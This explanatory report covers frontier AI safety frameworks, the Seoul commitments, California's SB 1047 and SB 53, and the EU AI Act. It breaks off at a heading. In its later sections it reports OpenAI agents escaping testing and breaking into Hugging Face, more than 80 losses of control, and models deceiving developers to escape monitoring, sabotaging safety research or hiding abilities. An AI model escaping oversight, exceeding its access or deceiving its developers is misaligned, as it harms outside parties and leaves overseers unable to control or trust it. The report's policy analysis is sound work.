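The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level requires stricter precautions than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. The policy defined level 3, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

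A model reaches Anthropic's capability threshold for level 3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what is already possible with search engines and textbooks. It also reaches the threshold if it could succeed on half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic chose these thresholds itself, with advice from outside experts. Its board of directors had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

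Anthropic's staff were to test each model for warning signs every three months and whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation that training would have needed without recent improvements in method. The tests were supposed to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the warning should come at 10. If a test just below 10 finds nothing, the next takes place before 40, which leaves some room for training to continue while staff study the result.

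This arithmetic works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with computation and staff can judge where the danger begins. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a firm upper limit on what a model could do. It promised to account for any further training a thief might do, and to ensure that a model's refusals did not hide its abilities.

To train or keep a level 3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and even a foreign state could do so only at significant expense. It would need further safeguards before anyone, including its own employees, used the model. Outside experts would have to spend many dozens of hours on each kind of threat trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and fail. The company would also use software to monitor for misuse and keep records of internal use for at least 30 days.

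**The pause clause.** If a test gave a warning and the security measures were ready, Anthropic would turn them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and study the risk. What happened next depended on what it found:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to level 3, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.
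- If the model had already passed level 3, Anthropic would lock away the weights at once. Senior staff, including the chief executive and head of security, would meet to decide whether to delete them.
- If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check for an emergency among existing ones.

The procedure did not name anyone to decide whether a test was too cautious, the decision that could end a pause most quickly. The board would have to approve a new test as a change to the policy, but no outsider had a vote. A Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, was to report to the board and the trust each quarter on how well the company was following the policy.

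Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and it later dropped the pause clause. Even the original clause left Anthropic to choose the threshold, run the test and interpret the result. Its advantage over the White House commitments was that employees, journalists and rivals could cite a specific promise if they learned that the company had ignored a warning.

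### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks of this kind. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by February 2025.

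Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes what the companies would do:

- assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use
- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them and give specific examples
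- say how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and what they would do if they failed
- assign responsibility and resources inside the company for all of this
- tell the public how they were carrying out the promises, and say what part outsiders played.

Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise covered development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a company from building a model for its own use. The White House commitments had contained no similar promise.

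But each company would set its own threshold, estimate the remaining risk and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. A company with a very high threshold could keep its promise and still build something most people would consider far too dangerous. Governments would advise on the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies could also withhold commercially sensitive information if they judged that publishing it would harm them disproportionately, although they were still supposed to share details with trusted bodies such as their own governments. Responsible Care was also weak because it let companies judge themselves.

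Some supporters of the promise also wanted regulation. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, hoped the commitment would lay the foundation for national laws.

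### Who published a framework, and what the frameworks promise

Publication was the easiest part of the Seoul agreement to check. Three of the original 16 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies by August 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies, having added Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The count does not show how many met the deadline, and xAI's framework was still a draft.

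In December 2025, the number of signatories with a suitable published framework was still twelve out of 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Adding those two gives eight failures, the total in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which notes that the eight included all three Chinese signatories. The agreement probably encouraged some companies to publish, since several frameworks appeared around the deadline, but it had no way to make the others do so.

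A company could publish a very weak document and still keep its promise to publish. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (December 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18.

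The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. A fairer comparison may be with a hypothetical company that matched the best promise any AI company had already made on each criterion. It would score 54 percent, three times the median.

No framework turned the Seoul promise to stop into a firm rule. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest on that criterion, with 50 percent each, and the other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI said it would halt development of the most dangerous class of model until it had suitable safeguards, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework still promised to pause training, but used weaker language about models already released. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" made a disaster possible, so it might continue if a rival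 had a similar model. xAI said only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily.

The thresholds were vague too. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But neither said how likely such a disaster would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of the same disaster call for very different precautions, and these figures don't show whether either chance would be enough to make the companies stop.

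Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to take competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another company had already created the same danger without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little risk. Under its stricter 2023 policy, dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous. The newer clause may make sense for a company acting alone, but if every company adopts it, one careless rival can lower the standard for all of them.

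None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write and publish their findings without interference. Most explained how they would decide whether to release a model, and ten scored at least 50 percent on this measure.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share results. The scores also depend on the judgement of the researchers, who disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other ratings differ because they also cover research and reporting. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 21 percent, while the ratings site AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

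## California: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a narrower law, 2024–2026

Companies could ignore or rewrite the frameworks they promised in Seoul because no law required them. California's legislature passed two bills to change that. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, which would have made frontier companies take reasonable care to prevent disasters and hire outside auditors. A group of experts whom Newsom had asked for advice then published a report. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which makes the largest companies publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of what it says. California's rules matter well beyond the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

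### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups called sponsors often propose a bill and help draft it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risks from AI; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation.

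The bill applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about 290 days to do that many. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill also covered some modified versions of these models if the changes cost at least $10 million. The cost condition protected small companies, but it would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If prices halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and fall outside the bill.

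In its final form, SB 1047 would have imposed these duties on developers:

- Before training, secure the model against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely.
- Before releasing the model or putting it to most internal uses, test whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as a cyberattack on infrastructure.
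- Take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and keep the model out of use if the risk remained unreasonable.
- From 2026, hire an independent auditor every year and publish the audit report, with redactions.
- Report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

The bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models attracted much of the attention. It applied only to models that a company directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so a developer that had published a model's weights did not have to shut down other people's copies. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quoted the requirement that developers have this ability in place before training began, so it also covered models that no customer had used.

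Courts apply the reasonable care standard in ordinary negligence cases. A company would still have written its own safety plan, but following a poor plan would not necessarily have protected it. A judge could have used expert testimony and other companies' practices to assess whether the plan was good enough, whereas the Seoul commitments left that assessment to each company.

### The August amendments and the lobbying

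Wiener made the largest changes in August 2024, after Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if he amended it. Anthropic argued that the state should hold companies responsible for causing disasters but should not dictate safety practices that nobody had yet worked out. It objected in particular to a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, and to fines for companies that had not yet caused harm.

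Wiener removed the agency but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. He replaced possible criminal charges for lying to the state with civil penalties. The bill now required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent disaster, replacing an earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance" that none would happen. The attorney general could seek the largest fines only after serious harm or when a violation created an imminent threat to public safety, although a court could still order a company to comply. The $10 million limit for modified models addressed complaints from developers who build on openly published ones.

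Some of these changes had good technical reasons. Nobody can give firm assurance about everything a model might do, as Anthropic had admitted in its own safety policy. The limit on early fines was a bigger concession. If a reckless shortcut has a one-in-100 chance of causing a disaster, and the company pays a fine only if the disaster happens, the fine must exceed 100 times the gain from the shortcut to deter a company that cares only about money. A disaster might also leave the company unable to pay. The bill capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum for a first violation would be $10 million, far less than 100 times the likely gain.

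After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, although he wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security and that a state law might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta warned that companies would stop publishing model weights if they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also campaigned against the bill. Few start-ups could have afforded to develop a model large enough for the bill to cover, but many built products on Meta's openly published models.

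Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, joined the opposition. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, also opposed the bill, writing that it would hurt universities, small companies and open models.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it. Supporters pointed out that the companies had already promised to test their models for these dangers. OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed the Seoul commitments three months before the August amendments. Their opposition to the bill suggests that they cared a great deal about who would judge whether they had kept those commitments.

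### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the claim that the state had no role in the matter. He objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. He also said the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

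In a California Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. Other supporters doubted Newsom's explanation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill with a lower size limit, or none.

SB 53 somewhat supports that suspicion. It uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, ignores most smaller models and does not address whether a system is used in a high-risk setting, yet Newsom signed it, so the size limit cannot have been a decisive objection. His wish for better evidence is more consistent with his actions, since on the day of the veto he announced that he had asked leading researchers to help the state develop rules. He may also have found the duties in SB 1047 too heavy, as the industry did.

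### The expert group

Newsom's group became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at the University of California, Berkeley. Newsom asked them to help develop workable safeguards based on evidence about frontier models' capabilities and risks. Drafting a bill was not part of their job, and their report took no position on any particular bill.

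The group reviewed published research and looked for lessons in the history of other technologies, but did no new tests of AI models. Tobacco companies had known much more about the harm from smoking than they told the public, and oil companies' own scientists had predicted global warming accurately. The group thought more openness and outside scrutiny could have revealed this evidence earlier. The early internet showed how hard it is to add security once a design has spread. The group also argued that governments can act on good predictions before a disaster happens. For example, people can predict the damage a nuclear weapon would do to a city without seeing one explode there.

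The group published a draft in March 2025 and took public comments for three weeks. It published the final version in June, adding that evidence from newer models gave stronger reason to worry about AI helping amateurs make weapons and about loss of control.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* made recommendations on five subjects:

- **Transparency.** Developers should disclose how they acquire data, what they do about safety and security, how they test models before release and what effects the models have afterwards.
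- **Outside verification.** Independent evaluators should check the companies' claims. Researchers who look for faults in good faith need legal protection, because a company can otherwise threaten to sue them or close their accounts.
- **Incident reporting.** Developers should have to report certain harms to the government, and users should be able to report them voluntarily. The system could start with a narrow list of harms and expand.
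- **Whistleblowers.** Legislators should consider protecting contractors as well as employees, and covering reports that a company broke its own safety policy even if it broke no law.
- **Thresholds.** Training computation is a convenient starting point because a company can estimate it in advance. But it is a poor measure of risk by itself, so legislators should combine it with other measures and revise it regularly.

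These recommendations address only part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. The experts agreed that size is an imperfect guide to danger, but they offered no measure of risk that was ready to replace it. Their recommendations on verification were closer to SB 1047, although they did not include its compulsory yearly audit.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster for researchers. He added the transparency rules that summer, after the experts finished their report. An analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action and Encode as sponsors again, along with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. A version from that summer would have required yearly independent audits from 2030. Amendments on 5 September narrowed the bill to the text that became law.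 According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the state senate approved it by 29 votes to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The table compares the three texts. The last column follows the copy of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | Expert report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, plus some modified versions | Start with computation, combine it with other measures and keep updating | Models over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies that earn over $500 million a year |
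| **Safety plan** | Write, publish and follow one, and take reasonable care | Disclose safety and security practices | Write, publish and follow one, with most of the content up to the company |
| **Dangerous models** | Be able to shut down, and keep the model out of use if the risk is unreasonable | No specific rule | No duty to shut down or hold back a model |
| **Outside checks** | Independent audit every year | Independent checks and legal protection for researchers | Describe the approach to using outsiders, with no compulsory audit |
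| **Incidents** | Report within 72 hours | Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees and many contractors | Consider contractors and breaches of company policy | Employees who work on serious safety risks |
| **Largest fine** | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, or 30 for a repeat, after harm or an imminent threat | None proposed | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

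In SB 53's findings, the legislature praised the working group's principles, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) described the act as adopting key elements of the group's report. The act adopted most of what the experts had said about disclosure and incident reports. It also protects employees who report violations of the act. These include a company's failure to follow its own framework, so the protection covers some breaches of company policy, as the experts had suggested. But it applies only to employees whose job involves addressing serious safety risks. An engineer on another team who reports a problem cannot rely on it, though older whistleblower laws may help. The act also gives outside researchers no legal protection for testing models in good faith.

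Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. The act sets no standard for the explanation, and a company can weaken its framework without the state's permission.

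A company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially changes an existing one. The largest companies must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, the results and how much outsiders took part. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the full version for five years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. This partly addresses METR's objection to relying on tests just before release. However, the summaries are exempt from public records requests, and no outsider has to check them.

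SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an AI agent escaped from a company's computers and stole hospital data without hurting anyone, the company might not have to report it unless the agent had deceived the company in that way or the theft amounted to a catastrophic risk coming true. SB 1047 would have been more likely to cover this case, because its definition included a model acting on its own in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

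The reporting deadline also runs only from when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring may learn of an escape weeks late without missing the deadline. The incident reports are confidential, so the public will see little of them. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, and only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue can be fined. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the act sets no fine if they don't. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company just above the threshold, and about 26 minutes' revenue for one earning $20 billion a year. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public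 finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine.

### A workable law or cover for a weaker one

Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* called it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and quoted Newsom's hope that other states would use it as a model. The law requires the companies it covers to publish a safety framework, which some of the Seoul signatories had promised to do but had not done. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework before anyone gets hurt, which the amended SB 1047 mostly ruled out.

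The policy writer Dean Ball, a defender of this approach, has argued that AI changes too fast for legislators to set the right technical standards, and that technologists should lead. His argument has some merit, since a detailed list of tests written in 2025 might have missed the risk of agents cooperating to escape from a test. Companies that have to revise their frameworks can respond to such a development if they want to.

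The group's origins support the less flattering interpretation. Newsom enlisted its leaders himself and announced this on the day he vetoed SB 1047. One of them, Li, had publicly opposed the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz, which had lobbied against it, was a major investor in her start-up, World Labs. Asking for a report also gave Newsom a respectable alternative to signing. The law firm Goodwin (2025) described SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that followed, and the later law does lack the bill's audit requirement and duty of care.

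The report itself doesn't look like the work of a captured group, though. It argued for independent verification, stronger protection for whistleblowers and action before a disaster, and SB 53 was weaker than the report on the first two. Legislators removed the bill's audit requirement after the report was published, but the report gave no technical reason to remove it. A shortage of qualified auditors might justify a delay, but the summer version of the bill had already allowed more than four years. The removal therefore looks more like a concession to make the law acceptable than a result of expert advice. The experts made it easier to pass a law in California, and legislators then adopted their less demanding recommendations.

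### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of "associated safeguards"

The first public dispute about whether a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said in the system card that this was its first launch classified as "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold, but treated it as though it had.

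The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its framework. Fortune (2026) reported that, for models with high cybersecurity risk, the framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities. The group argued that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place before release. If so, the company may have broken SB 53 both by failing to follow its framework and by making a misleading statement about whether it had.

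OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The system card, which Fortune quoted, had explained this interpretation at the time of release.

Gallagher's later article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gives the Midas Project's account. She writes that OpenAI also admitted it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If that is right, OpenAI's interpretation made the safeguards depend on a condition that it could not reliably test. She adds that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous. Both are critics of the company's approach, and the Midas Project made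 the original allegation, so none of them is neutral. OpenAI was not neutral either, and the system card's statement that it was "activating the associated safeguards" could easily suggest that it had activated all of them.

The law provides a defence for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but not for failing to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, and might have to rely on the company's account of what it intended. No independent body can settle such a dispute before a model goes on sale. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether the company had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard, this time for models it used internally.

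Google's update to its Gemini 3 Deep Think system, also in February 2026, raised a similar question about new tests. Under SB 53, each company explains in its own framework when a model has changed enough to need a new report. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The updated system scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. She has no direct proof, but an auditor with access to Google's records could have checked.

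### A law that enforces the company's own plan

Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the act took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law to enforce instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding promise about what Anthropic would do at each level. Anthropic presented the older policy as its voluntary view of good practice, which might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. On thezvi, Mowshowitz more bluntly described the arrangement as one document for the law and another "for real".

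SB 53 doesn't forbid this. It requires a framework on the ten subjects, and a company may keep other policies as well. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy. If that promise had been in the legal framework, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification within 30 days, and it could have been fined for breaking the promise before changing the text. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to what Anthropic says about either document, but failing to follow the voluntary policy is not in itself a violation.

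An example shows why a company might avoid specific promises under such a law. Suppose that promising to pause earns a company 2 units of benefit in trust from customers, staff and officials, but the promise has a one-in-two chance of later becoming inconvenient. The company would then lose 6 units in business if it kept the promise, or 2 units from bad press if it broke it.

Without a law, the company makes the promise and plans to break it if necessary. Its expected gain is 2 − ½ × 2 = 1. If a law adds an expected fine of 3 for breaking the promise, breaking it costs 5, which is still less than the 6 it costs to keep it. The expected gain falls to 2 − ½ × 5 = −0.5, so the company does better by promising nothing. With an expected fine of 10, the company would keep any promise it had made, but its expected gain from promising would be 2 − ½ × 6 = −1, so it still wouldn't make one.

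If the promise were worth 4 to the company, the higher fine would work as legislators hope. The company would expect to gain 4 − ½ × 6 = 1, so it would make the promise and keep it. Larger penalties can therefore make companies more likely to keep the promises in their frameworks, but also lead them to promise less. A legal minimum for what the framework must promise would stop companies from leaving out the difficult parts. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have had a similar effect, because a company could not have escaped it by writing a vaguer plan.

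SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million complicates this explanation, because it is so small for Anthropic that it seems unlikely to have driven the choice by itself. The company may have worried more about lawsuits or a public finding that it had broken the law. It may also have wanted to keep changing its voluntary policy without a legal process each time. The example fits Anthropic's decision but does not prove its motive.

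An audit alone would not solve the problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the document requires so little. She recommends standards written by someone other than the companies, and compares this with American accounting, where a private expert board writes the rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission also supervises FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. Ball's objection still applies, because accountants had decades to agree on what they were measuring, and frontier AI has few settled measurements.

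### California sues OpenAI under older laws

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older statutes: the Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code, section 17200 and following) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, the state's new AI law (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.10). The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, and California courts let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes.

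Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models in secure conditions with constant oversight, but removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

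The public nuisance claim goes further, because it does not depend on what OpenAI promised. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the argument that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in testing models unsafely. If the court accepts this, a company could lose even if it had followed its framework exactly. SB 53 does not prevent that, because its duties are expressly in addition to those under other laws.

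SB 53 provides for fines, but the two older laws in the complaint also let Bonta ask a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also wants the company to give up any profits from the conduct. The fines may be modest. Bonta asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these cases were confirmed attacks on outsiders. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the total would be $400,000. A court could count differently, for example by the number of people who saw a misleading statement, and reach a much larger sum.

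OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The two sides also disagree about how much the company has told the state. Bonta complains that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI denies obstructing Bonta and says it briefed his office several times. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) noted that Bonta's office still did not know the full extent of the incidents. This gap is unsurprising, because SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that many escapes need not be reported.

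Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's fines, but private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on behalf of four non-profits four days before Bonta's suit, asks for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The non-profits argue that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm they themselves predict. This claim is much broader than Bonta's and probably harder to win.

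No court had ruled on Bonta's allegations by early December. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit might lead to a court order for better monitoring, or that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, might force OpenAI to give a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could give the state some of the access that SB 53 does not give auditors, but only after the damage is done. Myrow points out that the public may never see much of the evidence if the two sides settle before trial.

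## The European Union: a code written by independent experts, 2023–2026

The European Union worked in the opposite order from California, where experts wrote a report and legislators then chose what to take from it. EU legislators first passed the AI Act, a law with broad duties that came into force in August 2024. Thirteen outside experts then wrote a code of practice that explains how companies can meet those duties. Companies may decline to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them if they don't.

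### From regulating uses to regulating models

In April 2021, the Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI according to how it was used. A company selling software that screens job applicants would have faced strict duties, and the maker of a spam filter almost none. This left a gap for general-purpose models, because thousands of products can run on one model and nobody can judge its risks from a single use.

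Critics of the Act often say that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 surprised the Act's drafters, an account that Uuk (2026) calls incomplete in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and had pointed out the gap in the draft's treatment of general-purpose AI in August 2021. The member states' governments, which negotiate laws through the Council, first discussed treating such AI separately in November 2021 and agreed on some duties in late 2022. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed tiered rules for "foundation models", the usual name at the time for large models that other products build on.

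The Council and Parliament then had to agree on one text, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented this by circulating a paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that companies would have published data sheets on their models, listing intended uses and the results of bias studies. The law would have covered only finished systems and their uses. The proposal resembled the chemical industry's Responsible Care code.

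The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both built models that the rules would have covered. The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and negotiators reached a deal in December. The three governments lost the main argument, since the Act imposes binding duties on the companies that build models, but most of the detail did end up in a code.

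### What the Act requires and what it leaves open

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of openly licensed models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

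Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act doesn't specify which tests to run, how much risk is too much or whether outsiders must do any of the testing. It required the AI Office, a new part of the Commission, to have a code written on these points. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, at least until formal European standards exist. The AI Office can have the code revised without amending the Act, which partly answers Dean Ball's objection that legislators cannot keep technical rules up to date.

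### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

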